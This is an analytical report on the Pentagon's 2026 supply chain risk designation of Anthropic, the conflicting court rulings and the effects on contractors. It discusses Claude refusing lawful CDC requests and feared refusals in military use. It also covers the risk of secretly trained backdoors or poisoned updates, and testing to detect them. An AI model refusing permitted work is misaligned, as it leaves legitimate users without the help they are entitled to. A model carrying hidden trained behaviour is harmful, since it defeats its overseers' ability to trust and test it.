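Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in the Pentagon's chain of operational decisions. He later said he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said there that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its two restrictions. Anthropic told the appeals court that it had never asked for an approval role, and Lin found no evidence that it sought any control beyond the usage policy.

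If Michael's account is accurate, Anthropic's offer was bad, because an officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company to answer the phone. But the offer was a proposed contract term, so the risk it posed was a procurement risk. The usage policy was purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it or to see how the military used Claude. An officer who went ahead without calling might have put the Pentagon in breach of contract, but Anthropic could not have stopped the model.

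The complaint about hostile press statements doesn't describe any of the four kinds of risk. Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for public relations. Government lawyers argued that a company's speech can be evidence of its intentions, which is reasonable in principle. Anthropic replied that a saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and kept quiet. That reply is persuasive, because a public quarrel invites closer inspection of the product. In court the government also cited an internal message in which Amodei accused the Pentagon and OpenAI of lying, but the press published it on 4 March, the day after the determination.

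The last complaint was that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, according to press articles in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

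The public record doesn't include the executive's words. A government lawyer told Lin that they were unsuitable for publication, but said the executive had questioned whether the use was right and the contractor had also become concerned. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to it.

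A military buyer has good reason to worry when a supplier questions an operation. Anthropic's query suggested a possible dispute over permitted uses, which is a procurement risk. It might also have made the Pentagon doubt that Anthropic would keep supplying new models. But it did not give Anthropic access to the models already in use.

Michael wrote that during the contract talks the risk had grown from "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into an unacceptable threat. All the events he listed were things Anthropic had said or asked for. Even the appeals court that ruled for the Pentagon wrote that the "nub of this dispute was contractual", in a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

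### From remote shut-off to poisoned updates

The government's main concern changed once the case was in court. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, government lawyers wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". They said that Anthropic might poison a new version by secretly training it to follow the company's own moral and policy judgments.

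Lin treated the change as one of several signs that the security rationale was a pretext. A more charitable explanation is that the Pentagon misunderstood how its copy of Claude worked and, once corrected, kept the part of its argument that still held. Michael's memorandum had mentioned unapproved changes by the vendor, so the concern about updates was not entirely new. But the memorandum emphasized interference during operations far more, and the government ended up with no evidence for that.

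The government also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It distinguished Anthropic from other vendors by saying that it could not trust the company, so a better technical inspection would not have answered its objection.

The "all lawful uses" clause would have settled the procurement dispute but offered little protection against sabotage. Government lawyers said the Pentagon worried that Anthropic might secretly alter a model, regardless of the rights the contract gave the department. A company prepared to do that could sign the clause and then break it.

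The government's behaviour fits some of its stated fears better than others. Leaving Claude on military systems for six months makes sense if the government feared future versions, because the installed copy could not change, but much less sense if it feared that Anthropic could shut Claude off during a war. Michael's email of 4 March is hard to reconcile with either fear, because he was close to a new contract with a company he had just described as hostile. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the press reported that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. Government lawyers replied that later events were outside the record on which the Pentagon had acted.

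### The government's strongest case

The case for caution about Anthropic is stronger without an accusation of sabotage. Even without malice, a vendor that openly trains its values into a model may produce one that refuses a lawful military task.

The appeals court relied heavily on this possibility. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles that includes balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. Anthropic has also disabled some tasks outright, such as making biological or nuclear weapons. The court wrote that such restrictions had "on more than one occasion" stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

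In the best-documented example, Claude refused some requests in 2025 from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work, and Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the solution.

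Government lawyers argued that the same thing could happen to soldiers. The example shows that a vendor's restrictions can block legitimate work by a government agency. It is weaker evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic trains differently, for example to handle classified material that the commercial model may refuse. The CDC also had to wait for the vendor to make an adjustment, which is acceptable in an office but not for a unit in combat.

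Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". According to Bot Mutiny, the court answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had similarly said at the May hearing that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

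This is a good reply to the argument about access. If the Pentagon keeps its present copy, Anthropic can't interfere with it, but the copy falls behind the models other armed forces use. If it installs a new version, it gets whatever Anthropic trained into that version. A government lawyer contrasted this with buying a rifle, which an army can take apart to check that the maker followed the specification.

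Testing reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. Lin wrote that the government had offered no evidence that the Pentagon's existing tests were inadequate. The government could have cited the published research on hidden triggers, which would have supported its case.

However, a trained refusal is usually much easier to find than a backdoor. If a new version wrongly refuses one in every 200 requests for lawful military work, a test with 500 independent and realistic requests has about a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one refusal. The Pentagon also knew which subjects to test most heavily, because Anthropic had said publicly which uses it opposed. A secret trigger is hard to find in any vendor's models.

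Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, emphasizes uncertainty. He argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to what happens when the vendor of a critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses". The government's lawyer in the appeals court likewise spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Even if everyone at Anthropic is honest, a commander who is unsure whether the next version will do a job can't make plans that depend on it.

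That argument gives the Pentagon a sound reason to prefer a vendor that accepts its terms, and to avoid relying on Claude alone for any vital task. It doesn't support the claim that Anthropic would secretly poison a model. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals court's decision, said at the hearing that she saw no evidence of "maliciousness". Lin added that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version. The Pentagon could therefore have refused the next version while it heard Anthropic's side, so fear of updates was a poor reason to act at once.

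### What the Pentagon could have done short of exclusion

Each concern had a narrower response, though none would have removed the concern entirely.

| Concern | A narrower response | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown or secret change during an operation | Keep Claude on systems Anthropic can't reach, check the model file's hash and rehearse a switch to another model | The company running the system could still fail |
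| Hidden biases or backdoors | Test every version with varied triggers, limit its permissions and have a person approve dangerous actions | A trigger that no tester tries |
| Drift | Keep the approved version and repeat the same tests at intervals | Knowledge that goes out of date |
| Refusals trained into a new version | Require a list of changed restrictions, test realistic missions and keep the old version until the new one passes | Rare refusals and undisclosed restrictions |
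| Approval by telephone | Reject the term or agree exceptions in advance | No agreement on the two prohibited uses |
| Press statements | Agree confidentiality rules for classified details and contract talks | Public disagreement about AI policy |
| Questions about an operation | Name one contact for such questions and require service to continue during a dispute | A vendor that declines to renew |

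The Pentagon already had part of the first response in place, because Anthropic could not reach its classified systems. The Pentagon was also testing new versions. A written list of changed restrictions would have made it clearer what to test.

No technical control could settle the disagreement over autonomous warfare and surveillance. The Pentagon needed another vendor for those uses, and Hegseth had told Amodei that it had many to choose from. The Pentagon could have kept Claude for other work or stopped using it altogether. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to a competitor.

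Anthropic listed the ordinary procurement powers the Pentagon could have used: ending the contract for its own convenience, declining to sign new ones, or negotiating with its main contractors to remove Anthropic as a subcontractor. The Pentagon could also have limited any exclusion to projects connected with autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Anthropic accepted throughout that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

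The government gave three reasons for going further. One was that cancelling its own contracts would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin replied that Michael had never mentioned this problem in his memorandum and that existing procurement rules seemed to cover it. Another reason was speed, but the phase-out was still under way at the end of July, nearly five months after the removal order.

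The appeals court accepted the third and best reason, which was that the Pentagon could choose "a clean break" over a detailed inquiry into how each main contractor used Claude. Such an inquiry would have been slow and uncertain because a contractor may not know which of its products contain Claude. But the same lack of knowledge makes a removal order difficult to carry out, as it does with the order against DeepSeek.

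Both laws allow exclusion only when milder measures are not reasonably available. Hegseth stated in his determination that none were, but Lin found nothing in the record showing which measures the Pentagon had considered. If the Pentagon replaced Claude, it would still need most of the technical measures in the table, because another vendor's model would be just as opaque and would also need regular updates.

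## The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude: two courts, two definitions of supply chain risk

Pete Hegseth used two laws to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March 2026: section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010, and FASCSA, the 2018 act behind the DeepSeek ban. Anthropic had to bring its challenges in different courts because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review an exclusion under FASCSA. Anthropic won its challenge under section 3252 but lost in the D.C. Circuit.

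### The wording of the two laws

Both laws define "supply chain risk" as the risk that someone might interfere with a product or system to affect how it works, but the details differ.

| Part of the definition | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
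| At what stage | From design to maintenance | From design to retirement |
| To what end | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" a system | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" a product or the information on it |
| What the law protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence or weapons | A broader range of information technology |
| Who can exclude a supplier | The defence secretary | The head of an agency |
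| Notice to the supplier | Not required by the law itself | Required first, except in urgent cases |

The malicious LiteLLM packages would fit either definition. A vendor that openly limits what customers may do with its product is harder to classify, because the terms "adversary" and "subvert" in one definition suggest hostility, while "any person" and "manipulate" in the other might not.

### Judge Lin's ruling on section 3252

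Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, argued in his risk memorandum that Anthropic's restrictions amounted to an "operational veto" and so met the definition of supply chain risk in section 3252. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument, holding that the law is directed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Congress was worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements.

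Lin wrote that asking awkward questions or bargaining stubbornly doesn't make a supplier a potential adversary. If it did, the secretary could exclude anyone he found difficult, and the limits in the law would mean nothing. She accepted that courts should defer to the government on national security, but said the government had given no concrete reason to expect sabotage.

Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The main dispute was over motive. In a post on 27 February, Hegseth complained of Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and in his memorandum Michael listed the company's statements to the press among the reasons its risk level had risen. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract terms quietly. Its lawyers had already undermined that argument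 by saying that the Pentagon feared secret tampering whatever rights the contract gave it. Lin concluded that signing the contract would not have protected Anthropic from the government's actions.

The government pointed out that it had kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements, which would have been odd if it wanted to punish the company for them. Lin thought the record showed officials working towards a contract by email while Hegseth separately made a public example of the company.

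Lin's third finding concerned due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the government takes something away. The designation damaged Anthropic's reputation and took away its right to compete for government work, so the Pentagon should have given it notice and a chance to reply. A reply might well have helped, because Michael had misunderstood how the Pentagon's copy of Claude worked. Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which required advance notice for Hesai, a Chinese technology company that the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company".

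The Pentagon had also skipped steps that section 3252 and its own rules require. Hegseth had to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work, but he sent them six identical letters that discussed no such measures. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Other buyers should not let an official who is in a dispute with a vendor decide whether that vendor is a security threat.

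Lin set aside the designation and granted an injunction that also covered President Trump's government-wide ban. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. The Pentagon remained free to replace Claude through ordinary procurement.

### The appeals court's ruling on FASCSA

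The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They gave the key verbs their dictionary meanings, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). To "manipulate" a product meant "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and to "deny" a function meant "to decline to grant or allow" it. CCIA, a technology trade association, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

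On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training restrictions into it, and denies a function whenever those restrictions make Claude refuse a task. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held, in a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The wording partly supports this reading. Congress already had the definition in section 3252 when it wrote FASCSA, but it replaced "adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate". It also attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, which could mean that the others don't require malice.

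The majority found that the exclusion had nothing to do with Anthropic's speech. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei published an article in January 2026 urging limits on AI-powered weapons in democracies. It acted only when Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" clause. In a passage reproduced by Reason, Katsas dismissed the insults in Hegseth's post because such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether government action is lawful.

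FASCSA normally requires notice before an exclusion, and Anthropic argued that the Pentagon had no urgent reason to skip it. The majority held that any error was harmless because Anthropic could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. The Pentagon had sent its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on 3 June. The majority rejected the due process claim for similar reasons.

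### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson thought FASCSA gave Hegseth no power to exclude Anthropic, so she did not address the question of speech. At the hearing in May, she had called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach by the department", as Courthouse News reported.

She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it. It comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and the word "otherwise" ties it to that list. She therefore read it as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She also cited the law's history as evidence that Congress had "nefarious actors" in mind. In her view, FASCSA does not apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes.

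The majority's reading also makes the other verbs largely redundant. If "manipulate" covers any skilful control of a product, it already covers nearly every act of sabotage, and Congress had no need to mention sabotage separately. Henderson's argument is weakest on "extract data", which appears in the same list. A company can extract data openly and without ill will, so not every item in the list is sinister.

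Henderson also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She added that, on the majority's reading, a contractor able and willing to enforce an unwelcome restriction is a certainty, not merely a risk.

### Where the rulings agree and conflict

The two rulings can both stand because they interpret different laws. The majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. Her ruling did not bind the majority on FASCSA, which she had no power to review.

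The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' military work, but Lin's ruling stops other agencies from enforcing the president's ban on Claude. The ruling also removes Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic.

The judges do disagree on the constitutional question, which is the same under either law. Lin found that speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions, whereas the D.C. Circuit found no causal connection between the two. This is partly because the courts reviewed different actions. The appeals court considered only the Pentagon's exclusion under FASCSA. Lin also considered the ban covering agencies with no military role and the order to contractors, which are much harder to explain as a reaction to one contract clause.

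The timing does not show whether the Pentagon was reacting to Anthropic's speech or to its refusal. Anthropic's advocacy and its two restrictions were both years old, and the Pentagon had tolerated them. The new event was Amodei's statement of 26 February, which both refused the clause and publicly criticised the government's position. The majority treated the statement as a refusal, while Lin treated it as speech. Michael's memorandum is better evidence than the timing, because in it he expressly cited the press statements as a reason for distrust. It is therefore hard to accept a finding that the speech and the exclusion were entirely unconnected.

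Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues, however, that refusing a contract term is not itself speech. A company may have noble reasons for declining to sell a product for certain uses, and may express them, but the refusal is still a business decision. The post adds that AI models are partly built from expression, such as Claude's written constitution, so a demand to build a custom model might raise a separate free speech claim.

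The courts also differ on whether a late hearing is good enough. The majority has a point that Anthropic eventually made its full case and changed nobody's mind. But Lin's view that it is not good enough seems more realistic. Hegseth had publicly said on 27 February that "this decision is final", and an official who has said that is less likely to be persuaded three months later than one who has not yet decided.

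### Which vendors fall outside the majority's definition?

If enforcing any restriction that the Pentagon dislikes counts as manipulation, few software vendors are clearly outside the definition. A mapping program licensed for 100 users might lock out the 101st, who is planning a rescue. A chatbot trained not to discuss nerve agents might not answer an army chemist working on an antidote. In both cases, the supplier skilfully controls its product and blocks a lawful use.

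A rival that signs the "all lawful uses" clause might also meet the definition, because its model could still refuse some requests, and the majority relied on Claude's built-in refusals as well as its contract restrictions. An open-weight model is also trained to refuse some requests, though the buyer can retrain it. The clearest exception is a supplier that sells a finished product with no restrictions in the contract or the code.

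Besides meeting FASCSA's definition of supply chain risk, the secretary must state in writing that an exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The D.C. Circuit can review the decision, but both judgements are the secretary's own, and the majority said that courts owe "more deference" when national security is involved. The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break even though, as Lin had found, the record did not show which alternatives he had considered.

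The best reply is that an armed force must be able to rely on its tools. If a model refuses an order during an attack, the soldiers are in the same danger whether its developer is malicious or principled. In a brief for the America First Policy Institute, Joel Thayer argued that a vendor's power to "withhold, alter, or condition access" can endanger operations even if the vendor doesn't intend sabotage. He added that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. Motives are also hard to prove, and an official who had to prove one might act too late.

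This reply shows that an open restriction can be a serious operational risk, but not that it is the same kind of risk as sabotage. An army can read an open restriction before it signs, test for it and buy another model for the prohibited work, none of which it can do about a change it doesn't know exists. Henderson's reading therefore seems better. It keeps the power to act against hidden tampering and leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude for any lawful reason. But under this reading, if ordinary procurement rules can't remove a subcontractor quickly enough, there is a gap in the Pentagon's powers that only Congress could properly fill.

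### Trying the mildest control first

Any organisation can use the less-intrusive-measures test that both laws contain:

1. Write down the risk in one sentence, including who might do what to which system.
2. List the controls that would reduce that risk, starting with the one that disrupts the fewest people.
3. Take the first control that leaves an acceptable risk.
4. Record why each milder control was not enough.

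The first step, stating the concern specifically, matters most because it shows which control would help. If the concern is that "Anthropic's contract forbids us to use Claude in autonomous weapons," the obvious remedy is to buy another model for those weapons. "We can't trust Anthropic" is too vague to suggest a remedy because it doesn't name an event that a control could prevent.

The table applies the test to the Pentagon, with the mildest step first.

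| Step | When it would be enough | Who has to change something |
|---|---|---|
| Buy another model for the disputed uses | Only the two prohibited uses are a problem | The units that want those uses |
| Decline to renew contracts for Claude | The Pentagon no longer wants Claude but can wait | Units that use Claude, over months or years |
| End the contracts early | It can't wait for them to expire | The same units, sooner |
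| Keep Claude out of named contractor projects | Claude could reach sensitive work through a subcontract | Contractors on those projects |
| Exclude Anthropic under a supply chain law | Hidden tampering is a real prospect and contract terms can't contain it | Every contractor that uses Claude in Pentagon work |

The natural comparison for the exclusion is ordinary non-renewal, which requires no finding that the vendor is dangerous, lets the vendor compete for the next contract, and gives other customers no reason to doubt the product. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the agreement's maximum value. That was Anthropic's own estimate, made for use in court, and it included the effects of the government-wide ban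 and the order to contractors. Still, most of the money at stake came from customers who had no part in the dispute.

The same test works on a smaller scale. Suppose the fictional Corrib Bank's American supplier forbids using its model to write debt-collection letters. The bank could use its second model for those letters and keep the first for everything else. If a manager instead recorded the restriction as a "security risk" in the supplier register, colleagues might stop using the model altogether, and the security team might spend a week searching for an intruder.

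### What contractors and other customers faced

Customers outside the Pentagon felt the effects within hours of the announcements on 27 February. Lin's order includes an internal State Department instruction to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). The Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency issued stop-work orders. On 2 March the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which a rehearsed exit plan would already have listed.

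More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no role in warfare. Trade associations told the court that their members had seen contracts ended and partnerships frozen. Some members did not know what to do about work that Claude had already helped produce.

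For these customers, the event was a procurement shock. The model worked as well on 28 February as the day before, and nobody had found malicious code in it, but a company could now lose its government business by using it. The security label made the shock worse, because a customer hearing "supply chain risk" could reasonably think it had to search its systems for a compromise. A notice that the Pentagon was changing vendors would not have caused that confusion.

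Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended the measures challenged in her court. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA exclusion, weighing what it called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs during a war. MeriTalk reported that contractors could then use Claude for other customers but not in their Pentagon work. Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, complained of "substantial business uncertainty" in AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

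That division is hard to apply. A company's engineers may write software for an airline in the morning and for the navy in the afternoon, with Claude built into their code editor. The company could solve the problem with separate accounts, separate computers and records of which tool produced which file, but dropping Claude completely may be cheaper. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider doing that, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Some suppliers to the International Criminal Court similarly withdrew further than American sanctions required.

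A contractor should first find out where it uses Claude, including inside other companies' products, and which of those uses serve a Pentagon contract. It should then read the restriction in each contract before removing Claude from anything else. Hegseth's broader ban on commercial ties had no legal basis, so a contractor that dropped Claude from its payroll office because of that ban did not have to.

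### Federal contract clauses on AI

The September ruling makes it harder for vendors to resist the "any lawful use" provision that Hegseth ordered for all Pentagon AI contracts in January. A vendor that refuses it now risks exclusion as well as a lost sale.

Civilian agencies often buy through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates government-wide contracts. In August 2025, GSA and Anthropic announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform on the day of the president's ban. Press reports in March 2026 described a draft GSA clause that would require vendors to license their AI to civilian agencies for any lawful government purpose. A draft clause isn't binding, so vendors would need to check the wording of their own contracts.

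An "any lawful use" clause settles what the customer may do, but a model trained to refuse certain requests will still refuse them after the vendor signs. An agency worried about refusals also needs the terms that would have helped the Pentagon, such as a list of changed restrictions with each new version and a deadline for fixing wrongful refusals.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or the full court. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. It also argues that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with earlier rulings and with Lin's. Anthropic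 warns that American companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words point to a narrower set of threats. The court had not decided on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse points out that the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. That is a short record, and appeals courts deny most petitions for rehearing en banc.

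If the court agrees to rehear the case, contractors will still have to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work while the judges consider what "manipulate" means, unless the court also suspends the exclusion.
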